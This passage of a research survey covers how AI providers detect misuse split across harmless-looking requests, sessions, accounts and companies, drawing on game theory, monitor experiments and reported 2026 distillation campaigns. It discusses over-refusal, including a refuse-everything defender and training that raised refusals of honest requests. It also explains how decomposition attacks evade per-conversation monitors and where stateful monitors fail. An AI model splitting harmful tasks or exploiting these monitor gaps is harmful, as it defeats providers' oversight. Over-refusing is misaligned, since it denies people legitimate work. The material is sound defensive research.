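Deterrence here depends on the outsiders having monitors of their own. If those 20 companies had none, the attacker could carry out the whole attack there with no risk beyond the pool's occasional false alarm, and a pool of 80 would deter nobody. A pool may therefore gain more from helping outsiders run a basic monitor than from improving its own test.

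Defenders also benefit if the attacker does not know which companies belong to the group. An attacker who spreads the trace evenly over all 100 companies, unaware that 80 of them pool their evidence, faces an 83% chance of detection instead of 40%. The group should therefore keep its member list private but advertise that it pools evidence, since a secret pool deters nobody. An attacker might still learn the list by probing, and some companies may prefer to announce their membership to reassure customers.

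### Deterring at every company with limited inspections

Human investigators, unlike automated tests, cannot work at every company at once, so a group that shares a team of them has to divide their time in a way that makes attacking unprofitable everywhere. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) considers one inspector, modelled on the IAEA, with fixed resources and two parties who might each break the rules. It calculates the resources the inspector needs to deter both when inspections can miss violations.

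How the inspector should divide effort between the two parties depends on how the chance of detection grows with effort. If the first hours of inspection add the most, the detection function is concave, and the inspector should use a fixed split. If an inspection achieves little until it is thorough, the function is convex, and the inspector should pick one party at random and inspect only that one.

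Suppose, as an invented example, that two companies each need a 20% chance of detecting an attack, and that a full day of investigation at either company always finds one. If r days of investigation at a company detect an attack with probability √r, dividing the time evenly takes 0.08 days in total, while spending it all at one company chosen at random takes 0.16. If the probability is r² instead, dividing the time evenly takes 0.89 days and choosing one company at random takes 0.63.

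Avenhaus and Kilgour warn that fixing the division of effort in advance can waste a lot of it. Companies fix the division when they each employ their own investigators. In the convex case, they need about 40% more investigation in total than a shared team that goes to one company at random. The random choice works only if the attacker cannot find out where the team has gone.

An inspector has to choose when to inspect as well as where, because the treaty language that Avenhaus and Krieger quote aims to deter "by the risk of early detection". *Distributing inspections in space and time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2013) considers several identical facilities that an inspector always visits at the start and end of a period, with a limited number of extra visits in between to shorten the time to detection. Researchers had solved only special cases by then, and Avenhaus and Krieger used these to conjecture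 a simple solution to the general problem. Their later monograph includes a model with several facilities and any number of extra visits.

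## Attacks assembled from harmless-looking requests

In the models so far, attempts leave some trace, and defenders who combine enough traces can detect the attack. Some attacks leave no such traces, because each request is one that honest users make every day and only the combined answers do harm.

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives an everyday privacy example. Someone tells a friend something in confidence, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the confider's employer. Anyone who reviews these steps one at a time finds nothing wrong, but together they harm the confider.

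*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can give away dangerous knowledge through a series of answers that are each acceptable. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that the pieces can also come from different models, so testing each model alone is not enough. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) models the problem as a game and proves what a defender has to remember.

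### The sequential mosaic game

The game has one attacker and one defender and lasts a fixed number of turns, N. On each turn the attacker sends a request, and the defender answers or refuses. Each conversation has an objective, benign or malicious, that the defender does not know. La Malfa and colleagues assign no probabilities to these objectives. They require the defender to be safe against every malicious objective, and they measure its usefulness on the benign objective it serves worst.

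The game defines harm separately for each turn (a request and its answer) and for the whole transcript. In a mosaic attack, every turn is harmless but the transcript is harmful. The defender loses 1 if the transcript is harmful and nothing otherwise, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Helpfulness to honest users has a separate score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a prize is buried under one square of a map, and an AI agent answers visitors' questions about the grounds. A treasure hunter has a clue that reads "row 7, in line with the old oak". The hunter asks the agent to translate the clue, then asks in a second message which column the old oak is in. A gardener asks about roses and then asks exactly the same question about the oak.

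### Why the defender needs a memory

Theorem 4.1 is about a defender that sees only the current request. It has three premises, which the question about the oak satisfies:

- In some benign conversation, answering the request is useful, and refusing it makes the conversation worthless. The gardener needs the column.
- In some malicious conversation, any answer to the request completes the harm and a refusal prevents it, whatever the defender said on other turns. The hunter already has the row.
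- The request and its answer are harmless by themselves. The column alone does not locate the prize.

The theorem shows that this defender cannot prevent all harm and still be of any use to the gardener. The defender sees the same words in both conversations, so it answers with the same probability p in both. The hunter therefore finds the prize with probability at least p. Preventing all harm requires p = 0, which means the gardener never gets an answer. The proof does not use the third premise, which only distinguishes a mosaic from an openly harmful request.

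The second premise is stronger than it looks, because the theorem does not cover a hunter who has no clue and must ask the agent for both the row and the column. In that case, an agent without memory could keep the prize safe by refusing the row to everyone and giving the column to anyone. The gardener would still get an answer, but honest visitors who wanted the row would not.

Remembering a fixed number of recent requests does not solve the problem in general. If the agent sees only the last ten, the hunter can send the clue, ask ten questions about the weather and then ask about the oak. La Malfa and colleagues prove that for any window shorter than the conversation, there is a game in which the defender fails this way. Their window excludes the defender's own replies, because a defender could use those as notes to carry information forward indefinitely. Limiting conversations to ten requests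 would help only if the hunter could not start another conversation.

### The watchman

La Malfa and colleagues' solution is a "watchman", a running summary of the conversation. On each turn, the defender updates it using the old summary, its own last reply and the new request. In the treasure hunt, the summary can be a single yes or no that records whether the visitor has shown the agent the clue.

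A request is unsafe to answer if an answer now could lead to harm even if the defender refused everything afterwards. The defender uses the summary to refuse unsafe requests and answer the rest. By Theorem 5.1, this prevents all harm and still gives honest users some help, under four conditions:

- The summary is exact, meaning that it never treats a history where answering is safe and one where it is unsafe as the same.
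- Refusing every request never causes harm.
- Whenever an honest user needs an answer, giving it is safe.
- If several honest users look identical to the defender, one answer can help them all.

The first two conditions are enough for safety. In any conversation, the last request the defender answered was safe to answer, and the defender refused everything after it, so by definition no harm could follow. If the defender answered nothing, the second condition applies.

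The third condition rules out the hardest case, in which a surveyor honestly needs both the row and the column and asks for them in the same words as a hunter. The defender can't tell the two apart even if it remembers the whole conversation, so it must either refuse the surveyor or accept some risk.

If a harmful set has m pieces, an exact watchman may need 2^m states, one for each combination of pieces that could have appeared so far. Suppose it used the same state for "row only" and "column only". A request for the column would then complete the set in the first case but not in the second, and the watchman could not distinguish the two cases. The general proof works in the same way, by supplying the pieces missing from one of two combinations. Twenty pieces therefore require over a million states, but twenty bits of memory are enough to record which pieces have appeared.

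Knowing which combinations are harmful may be harder. If the defender can test only one combination at a time and the results follow no pattern, checking a new request against 20 stored items may take about a million tests. A single test of all the items together is enough if adding pieces never makes a harmful set harmless. That condition probably holds for most secrets, since people rarely forget what they know when they learn more. But the single test requires a judge that can recognise a harmful set in a long and mostly irrelevant record.

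Real watchmen will make mistakes. If a watchman misses each unsafe request with probability at most β, the chance of harm over N turns is at most Nβ. A miss probability of 0.1% therefore limits the chance of harm to 10% over 100 turns. If helpfulness is the sum of the help given on each turn, a false-alarm probability of 5% reduces the help honest users get by at most 5%, however many turns there are.

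These bounds use worst-case error rates, not averages. La Malfa and colleagues show that the rule for spotting a harmful set can be easy to learn from labelled examples, at least when the possible pieces are known. But a monitor that is right on 99.9% of ordinary histories can still fail every time against an attacker who chooses from the remaining 0.1%.

### Why a useless defender is an equilibrium

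The safety part of the game has a trivial solution. If refusing never causes harm, a defender that refuses everything gets the best possible payoff, zero. No attacker can do any better against it either, so this is a Nash equilibrium (Proposition 6.1), but the defender is useless to every honest user. Most of the earlier inspection games penalize the defender for false alarms, but the safety payoff here does not.

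This matters in practice because developers train models by having an attacker and a defender play against each other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) proves that, for single requests, every response is safe once such training reaches equilibrium. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero, which lets the defender avoid any negative score, but a defender that refuses every request provides the same guarantee.

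La Malfa and colleagues instead look for the most helpful defender among those that never allow harm. They prove that the watchman defender is optimal under further assumptions, mainly that help adds up across turns and that an attacker could reach and exploit any state in which the watchman makes the defender refuse an honest user.

In the experiments, training a defender could also make it refuse more honest requests. On one set of test requests, training a Gemma model as a defender lowered the attacker's success rate from 42% to 36% but raised refusals of honest requests from 0.1% to 10.6%. A Qwen model did better, with attack success falling from 15% to 7% and refusals of honest requests rising from 1.4% to 6.7%.

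### Many attackers are equivalent to one

An attacker can also divide the pieces among several people or accounts. La Malfa and colleagues prove that this makes no difference if the attackers share an objective, see the same history and can coordinate their random choices. A single attacker could send any mixture of requests that the group sends, and the group can copy any single attacker by using a shared random signal to choose what each member sends. Attackers who cannot coordinate fully have fewer options, so a defender that is safe against the single attacker is safe against them too.

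The proof assumes that the defender sees all the requests together, though it doesn't need to know who sent each one. An attacker therefore gains nothing by using a hundred accounts against a company that treats all its traffic as one conversation. The proof does not cover traffic split among many companies, because each sees only part of it.

### Several defenders who each see some of the pieces

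La Malfa and colleagues consider only one defender. The extension below uses the same reasoning but is not a published result.

Suppose Company 1 knows the row, Company 2 knows the column, and a hunter who starts with no clue needs both. Honest visitors also ask each company for its half. Each company remembers every request it has received but can't see the other's. Company 2 has received only one question from the hunter, and an honest visitor would ask the same one, so it answers both people with the same probability, p₂. Company 1 likewise answers both with probability p₁. If the companies decide independently, the hunter gets both halves with probability p₁p₂. This is zero only if at least one company refuses to give its half to anyone, however good its own memory is. The same is true if more companies hold one piece each.

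Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two AI agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, and that a group is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include some minimal unsafe set. Checking each company alone therefore cannot show that the group is safe.

Control theorists have worked out when separate defenders are enough. They study systems with several supervisors, each of which can observe some events and block some. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for the supervisors to enforce a rule exactly. The first is that no unblockable event can break the rule. The second, coobservability, is that whenever the next event would break the rule, some supervisor can both block it and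 tell from its own observations that it should. The treasure hunt fails the second condition because Company 2 can withhold the column but cannot tell whether the hunter has the row.

The usual remedies are to change how the supervisors' decisions are combined or to let the supervisors communicate. Komenda and Masopust (2014) take the second approach in *Decentralized Supervisory Control with Communicating Supervisors Based on Top-Down Coordination Control*, where supervisors exchange information about events through a coordinator for their group.

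The companies need to share only a joint record of which protected pieces each person has received, not their full logs. The record takes one bit per piece for each person. At each request, Company 2 needs even less, just a yes or no on whether the person already has all the other pieces. The companies also have to agree in advance on which combinations are harmful. And they have to process requests for the same set one at a time, or the hunter could ask both companies at once and get both halves before either updated the record. Sharing lists of blocked users would not replace the record, because neither company ever sees a reason to block the hunter.

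### Whose memory it has to be

The joint record is about people, but companies see only accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study this problem for a single service in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They compare two cases. In the first, several accounts belong to an attacker who combines the answers. In the second, the accounts belong to unrelated users, but the traffic is identical. Any policy based on the traffic must therefore act the same way in both cases. Cleverer text analysis does not help, because its results would also be identical.

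The table applies this to the treasure hunt. The companies answer unless their record shows that the other half is already out.

| Record | Hunter with one account | Hunter with two unlinked accounts | Two gardeners who want one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own requests | finds the prize | finds the prize | both get answers |
| Shared, one record per account | stopped | finds the prize | both get answers |
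| Shared, one record for all users | stopped | stopped | the second is refused |
| Shared, one record per group that combines answers | stopped | stopped | both get answers |

Only the last kind of record stops every hunter without turning gardeners away, and it requires information that the traffic may not contain. Researchers have tested monitors with memory across accounts, but even a monitor with perfect memory cannot link two accounts if nothing in the traffic connects them. Sun and colleagues suggest linking accounts through other sources, such as verified identities, payment records or privacy-preserving credentials.

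They also calculate what the defender loses without that link. Suppose the attacker tries once for each piece, and nothing in the traffic distinguishes the attacker from honest users who want the same piece. For one protected set, the attacker's lowest possible success rate is 1 − B/D, or zero if B exceeds D. Here B is the average number of honest requests that the defender blocks, and D is the number of honest requests for the least requested piece. If 50 honest visitors want the row and 10 want the column, D is 10. The defender can protect the prize completely by refusing every column request, which blocks all ten honest ones. If it instead tosses a single coin to decide whether to refuse them all, it blocks five honest requests on average and halves the hunter's chance of success.

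Sun and colleagues tested this theory on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. Stopping every attack meant refusing 17.5% of the honest requests when each honest user appeared under a new identity, but only 0.8% when honest requests for each piece came from a stable, recognisable group. The lower figure applies only to an attacker who never retries. A reference monitor that could see who combined the answers stopped every attack without refusing any honest request.

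### Limiting leaks without a shared memory

Companies could instead limit how much each answer reveals. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most ε of some forbidden knowledge, k answers leak at most kε, as long as the answers are independent once that knowledge is fixed. Their proof is for separate conversations with one model, but the bound also applies to separate companies under the same assumption. The companies would then have to agree on a leakage budget rather than keep a joint record.

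A company can meet the budget by giving the real answer with some probability and a blank otherwise. Suppose an attacker sends one request to each of a hundred companies, the total leak allowed is 1 unit, and the most revealing answer leaks 0.1. Each company may then leak 0.01 on average, so it can give a real answer only 10% of the time, and honest users lose 90% of the benefit. With a thousand companies, they lose 99%. Honest users lose much less if the companies share a joint record that correctly links accounts, because a company then has to refuse only the request that would complete a harmful set.

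## What monitoring across accounts has caught on AI services

A joint record is easiest to keep when one company holds all the logs. A company that sells access to an AI model already has every account's requests and can combine them without asking anyone. But standard monitors score one conversation at a time, so an attacker who uses a hundred accounts at one company can face the equivalent of a hundred defenders that share no information.

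### Grouping similar requests

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for related requests from different accounts while an attack is still in progress. It handles each new request in four steps:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores them for suspiciousness from 0 to 1. A standard monitor stops here.
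2. Another model converts the conversation into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar conversations. The monitor compares the list with the centres of its existing clusters and assigns the conversation to the nearest ones. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations and discards duplicates. The monitor orders a review if the new request looks suspicious by itself, or if enough earlier conversations in the cluster have moderately high scores that add up to more than a threshold.
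4. In a review, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier conversations and decides whether to allow it.

The monitor is fast enough for live traffic because it compares each request with a limited number of clusters rather than with every past conversation. About 99% of requests take little longer than under a standard monitor, while the few that go to review are delayed more.

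Like the mixed scheme for the hundred companies, this design keeps separate tests alongside the pooled one. The main difference is that this monitor adds up scores only within a cluster, so the sum excludes most ordinary traffic.

The monitor links requests by their content, without information about who owns each account. This helps against an attacker with many accounts, but Sun and colleagues' argument implies that the monitor cannot distinguish that attacker from unrelated customers who send the same requests.

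### How much the grouping helped

In the test attacks, a supervising AI model split a hacking exercise into narrow pieces and gave them to worker agents, each working in a new conversation that did not include the overall goal. The supervisor could not solve any of the hard exercises alone, but it solved about 37% of them with stronger models as workers.

In a preliminary comparison, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation but only about a fifth of the distributed ones. It did much better in the main test, where a campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

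For the main test, Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks in recorded traffic from coding agents and web chats. They used either 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one and repeated the test five times with new benign samples. Both monitors used the same language model as judge. The table gives the share of attacks caught (recall) and the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refused something.

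| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | With grouping | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | With grouping | 65.8% | 1.5% |
| 100, looser settings | Standard | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100, looser settings | With grouping | 85% | 4.3% |

Grouping also caught attacks earlier. With a hundred benign conversations for each harmful one, a standard monitor caught 68% of campaigns, and the 99th-percentile number of harmful steps before detection was 37.2. A grouping monitor caught 85% of campaigns and reduced that number to 25.4. Part of this improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns, because Brown and colleagues score a missed campaign as if it were detected at its end.

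Grouping helps here, but much less than pooling did in the idealised examples. It adds roughly 10 percentage points to the chance of detection and halves the false alarms needed to catch 85% of campaigns. Pooling raised the hundred companies' chance of detection from 13% to 91% and cut the false alarms they needed for deterrence more than a thousandfold.

Part of the difference comes from how the two cases count false alarms. The hundred companies allowed a 5% chance of even one false alarm across the whole group, so each separate test had to be very strict. The standard monitor in this study may refuse something in 1.5% of benign conversations. One test stream mixed 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 benign ones, so at that rate the monitor could interrupt about 400 benign conversations. When that many false alarms are allowed, separate tests already catch a good deal, and pooling adds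 less.

Pooling evidence is also harder in practice than in the formulas. One language model produces all the suspicion scores, so their errors are probably correlated, and even slight correlation greatly weakened the pooled sum. Grouping also fails when the pieces of an attack have nothing visible in common, because they end up in different clusters and their scores are never added together.

### What happens as benign traffic grows

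Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of grouping shrinks as benign traffic becomes very large. The figures above show only a slight decline. Grouping eliminates between a quarter and a half of the standard monitor's misses when there are ten benign conversations per harmful one, and about a quarter when there are a hundred.

Both monitors catch fewer campaigns in the larger stream, but much of that drop is probably due to the stricter false-alarm rate. The standard monitor's detection rate falls from 75% to 55%, even though it evaluates each conversation separately and extra benign traffic should not affect its detection rate at a given setting.

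A plain sum over all traffic would lose much more sensitivity, as the hundred companies' pooled test did when the pool grew to 10,000 and the attack stayed the same size. Clustering avoids most of this loss by keeping unrelated traffic out of the sum, but some remains because a larger service also has more honest customers whose requests resemble the attack.

A real service may have far more than a hundred benign conversations for each harmful one. At a false alarm rate of 1.5%, a service with a million benign conversations a day would wrongly refuse something in 15,000 of them. A company would probably have to set a much stricter threshold, and nobody has published how much of the advantage would remain.

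The test may also overstate how well the monitor works. All the attacks came from one system working on one kind of task, so they may have been more alike than campaigns by unrelated criminals would be. The test policy also forbade every hacking exercise. Brown and colleagues warn in their instructions to the reviewing model that this policy can block legitimate security work.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

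In the same study, six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which an outside attacker normally could not.

Brown and colleagues found that related requests sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, which delayed a review, so they assigned each request to several related clusters. Ambiguous conversations could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms, so they kept only the most suspicious distinct conversations as evidence.

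The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions in which attackers tried to mislead the reviewing model, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though it wasn't designed to. People who develop a jailbreak try many variants, often under new user names, and the variants resemble one another. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Extra activity within one conversation raised that rate only at first.

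This is encouraging for defenders because it means attackers leave evidence as they learn. A company that connects attempts from different accounts can use an attacker's practice attempts as a warning. But Brown and colleagues concede that an attacker who works hard at concealment can still complete part of a task.

### Monitors that assume one identity

A simpler approach is to combine all of one account's conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 biology questions that well-protected models usually refuse and weak models cannot answer. When a weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts and asked GPT-5 those instead, the share of correct answers rose from about 1% to 51%.

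A detector that looked at one prompt at a time could barely recognise the parts of the attack. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random benign one, was 0.60, and guessing would score 0.50. Training the detector on examples of the attack raised its AUC to 0.76.

The stateful version keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, out of a history of up to 400, and a language model judges them together. The score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small trained detector as judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with a much larger model. Collecting the evidence therefore helps most when the judge is good at seeing how the prompts relate to each other. False alarms still increased significantly when harmful prompts made up only a small share of an attacker's history.

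The monitor in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) instead records which components of an attack each user has obtained. Experts first list the components of each attack they want to prevent. After every session, a language model marks which of these components the AI system actually supplied, and the monitor adds them to the user's list. It flags the user when the list contains a large enough share of any one attack's components. This record is close to the memory in the treasure hunt, which stores one bit per piece.

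The first experiment tested whether splitting a task across sessions helps an attacker. In 1,080 runs with nine models and two harmful tasks, the models supplied at least half of the components 18.7% of the time when the attacker asked for everything in one message. The rate was 26% when the attacker asked over several turns of one conversation and 37.4% when the attacker used separate sessions. The effect varied by model, and two models showed no meaningful increase.

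Isak and Dressman then compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. The precision figure for Magnet follows from the combined score they publish.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Precision (share of flags that were correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judges the user's 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet's list of components | 75.0% | about 95% |

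Almost all of the gain comes from having any memory across sessions. Magnet's lead over the 20-message memory is three percentage points, or about five attacks if half of the scenarios were attacks. When the researchers filled the history with up to 25 copies of one session, Magnet's detection rate fell from 73% to 66%, while that of the 20-message memory fell from 59% to 43%.

Magnet's high precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half of the scenarios were attacks, its figures imply that it wrongly flags about 3.6% of harmless users. At that rate, on a service where one user in a thousand is an attacker, only about one flag in fifty would be correct. Magnet also misses any attack whose components nobody has listed in advance.

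Both per-user monitors are designed on the assumption that an attacker keeps one identity. Isak and Dressman state this assumption and leave attackers with several accounts to future work. If an attacker collects each component through a different account, Magnet records only one component per account and may flag none of them. Isak and Dressman suggest keeping records by payment method, device or network address instead, since new ones are harder to get than new user names.

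Memory helped the per-user monitors more than the monitor that groups requests by content. Magnet caught about 30 percentage points more attacks than a detector without memory, compared with roughly 10 points for the grouping monitor. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the larger gain for per-user monitors is consistent with Sun and colleagues' result that stopping every attack burdens honest users far less when their identities are stable.

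### Large-scale copying of AI models

The largest publicly reported campaigns across many accounts are attempts to copy a model through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but a competitor can also do it secretly, in violation of the stronger model's terms of service. The attacker wants as many answers as possible, and each request can look like ordinary work.

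In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. For comparison, an Anthropic analysis of cyber misuse drew on 832 accounts the company had banned over a year.

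Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them:

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts, where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | – |
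| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

These total about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies with high confidence, but Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports the claims as accusations.

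The attackers spread their requests very differently. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent almost 3 million requests a day, or about 860 per account. In the ten days for which Anthropic gives a figure, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Many ordinary users send more than that, so a monitor that counted each account's requests would have been unlikely to flag Moonshot's accounts.

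Anthropic describes a request for careful data analysis that looks harmless on its own and becomes recognisable as part of a campaign only when tens of thousands of variants arrive from hundreds of accounts. The square-root law implies that pooled monitoring should work well against an attack this large.

Detection still came late for at least some of the campaigns. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the answers to help train three versions of its Qwen models. In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation significantly improved models with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic did better against February's MiniMax campaign, which it detected before MiniMax released the model it was training.

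### How investigators linked the accounts

In February, Anthropic used network addresses, request metadata, and shared infrastructure, as well as the text of requests, to link accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. In some cases other companies had seen the same attackers on their own services and confirmed the attribution. This fits Sun and colleagues' advice to look for links outside the requests.

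Such links matter even more when the requests come from real customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers were honest and had ordinary tasks, so even a perfect content filter would have classed many of these requests as harmless.

According to Anthropic, SenseTime used transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude that data vendors had collected. A buyer of such transcripts doesn't need to make any attempts itself, so monitoring its accounts would not reveal the purchase.

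Accounts don't match attackers one to one in other ways too. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one account could serve several attackers. Criminals use stolen access keys, which makes their requests appear under an honest customer's name. Blocking the account stops the attack but harms that customer.

Google's September 2026 report describes related cases in which attackers steal AI credentials and take over victims' cloud services, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In one case described by SecurityBrief, an intruder switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account and sought more computing capacity for them. Google disabled accounts and other assets linked to several of the campaigns.

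Bans often had only a short effect. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. A reseller serving biology researchers in countries where Claude is unavailable returned within days of a ban. These are further examples of the problem of cheap identities, at a scale where losing thousands of accounts is an ordinary business cost.

Anthropic tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them all together, rather than banning them one by one. It can also require users of suspicious accounts to verify their identity. This makes the next account harder to use as well as the current one, so it should deter attackers more than another ban would.

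### Smaller campaigns

Most of the other campaigns in Anthropic's September report used far fewer accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news, including at least 1,500 headlines. The person used the same format for every batch, and Anthropic has since built detectors that use this format to recognise new accounts. The company's defences can therefore also track the attacker's habits, which are harder to replace than an account.

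A group in Russia that worked on software for attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. An inspector who checked one account at random would have had an eight-in-nine chance of finding nothing, but investigators who connect the accounts need to find only one that gives the group away.

Another case closely resembles the attacks assembled from harmless-looking requests. An Iranian attacker used free accounts registered under 16 organisations to develop malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the attacker divided the work into smaller tasks across sessions.

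None of these cases can show what share of campaigns Anthropic catches, because the report covers only the ones the company found. In the laboratory tests, researchers know exactly how many attacks they hid, but they have to guess what real attacks and real traffic look like.

### Where one company's view ends

Almost all of this monitoring pools evidence within one company, but several of the 2026 campaigns used more than one provider. In one, a Chinese company ran a network of more than 20 dating apps in which Claude wrote messages for over 4,700 invented people. These personas talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. A different provider's model suggested replies for paid workers, and another model made the profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

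Other attackers chose providers by the strength of their safeguards. The reseller for biology researchers used a competitor's model for sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic also says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's best-protected public model and turned to another American company's leading model, while an older Claude model graded the answers. A refusal at one company can therefore send an attacker to another, much as a partial pool pushed the attack towards the companies outside it.

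Model copying also affects the whole industry. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) published its findings on the last quarter of 2025, which included a rise in attempts to copy models through legitimate access, according to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state backed hackers*. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a broader shift among attackers towards industrial-scale use of AI. Just Security reports that three leading American developers disclosed large copying campaigns in February. OpenAI and Anthropic both named DeepSeek.

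The closest real counterpart to the hundred companies is an attack on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic attributes it to a Russian-speaking criminal. The attacker found one method that worked and repeated it against every target with small changes. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to get it failed. A warning from the first company could have reached the others before the attacker did, but only if the companies had already agreed to share it.

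## What defenders lose by allocating effort separately

Human investigators can review only a few cases a day, so companies have to choose where to send them. An attacker who can work out that choice will strike where nobody is looking. How much defenders lose by choosing separately depends on whether they share an aim or each protect only themselves.

### Security games

The Stackelberg security games used to plan air marshals' patrols model this kind of choice. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) sets out the standard version, in which each of the defender's resources follows a schedule, a set of targets that it covers together. An air marshal's schedule, for example, is an outbound flight and the flight home. The defender's random choice of schedules gives each target a coverage probability, and the attacker, who knows these probabilities, strikes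 the one target with the highest expected payoff.

Each target has four payoffs, one for each side when it is covered and one for each side when it is not. Coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, and a second resource at the same target adds nothing. If all targets are identical, the attacker strikes the least covered one, so the defender's result depends only on the lowest coverage probability.

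### Defenders with a common aim

*Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games* (Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues, 2013) studies several defenders who want the same outcome but schedule their resources separately, as the Coast Guard and police departments do at the port of New York. The price of miscoordination is the worst-case ratio of what they achieve with a joint schedule to the best they can achieve with independent ones. The independent defenders still agree on their probabilities in advance, but each makes its own random draw to decide where to go on a given day.

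Jiang and colleagues' first example has two defenders and three identical targets. In an AI version, two companies use the same plugin, and each has one investigator, who can check either their own company's product or the plugin. A successful attack on any of these three targets is equally bad for both companies.

With a joint schedule, the companies pick one target at random each day to leave unchecked. Each target is then checked with probability 2/3.

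Suppose two companies each have one investigator, who can check either the company's own product or a plugin both companies use. Without a shared schedule, each investigator independently checks the company's own product with probability x and the plugin with probability 1 − x. The plugin goes unchecked with probability x², when both investigators check their own companies' products. The best plan makes all three targets equally likely to be checked, so x = 1 − x², which gives x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. With a shared schedule, each target could be checked with probability 2/3, about 1.08 times as high. The companies lose this coverage because both investigators check the plugin on about 15% of days.

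The loss grows when more defenders overlap. Jiang and colleagues consider a row of identical targets. Between each pair of neighbouring targets is one defender, who can cover either of them. The first line of the table is the example above. The other two lines apply the same calculation to longer rows and are not published figures.

| Defenders | Targets | Coverage with a joint schedule | Coverage with independent schedules | Ratio |
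|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 67% | 62% | 1.08 |
| 10 | 11 | 91% | 73% | 1.24 |
| 100 | 101 | 99% | 75% | 1.32 |

Independent defenders never quite reach 75% coverage of every target, however long the row. To give the first target 75%, the first defender must spend more than half its time there, which leaves less than half for the second target. The second defender must then spend at least half its time on the second target, because two independent halves give exactly 75%. The same reasoning applies to each defender in turn, so the last target, which only one defender can reach, gets at most half of that defender's time and falls short of 75%. The price of miscoordination for identical targets is therefore at least 4/3.

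The ratio of the defenders' payoff under the best joint schedule to their payoff under the best independent one is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Jiang and colleagues prove this by starting from the best joint schedule and changing it so that no two defenders cover the same target at once. Each defender then keeps its part of the schedule but randomizes independently. A target with coverage C under the joint schedule now has coverage of at least 1 − e^(−C), which is never less than 63% of C. The best independent schedule does at least as well as this one. The proof requires that a resource can skip part of its schedule.

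### When the loss has no limit

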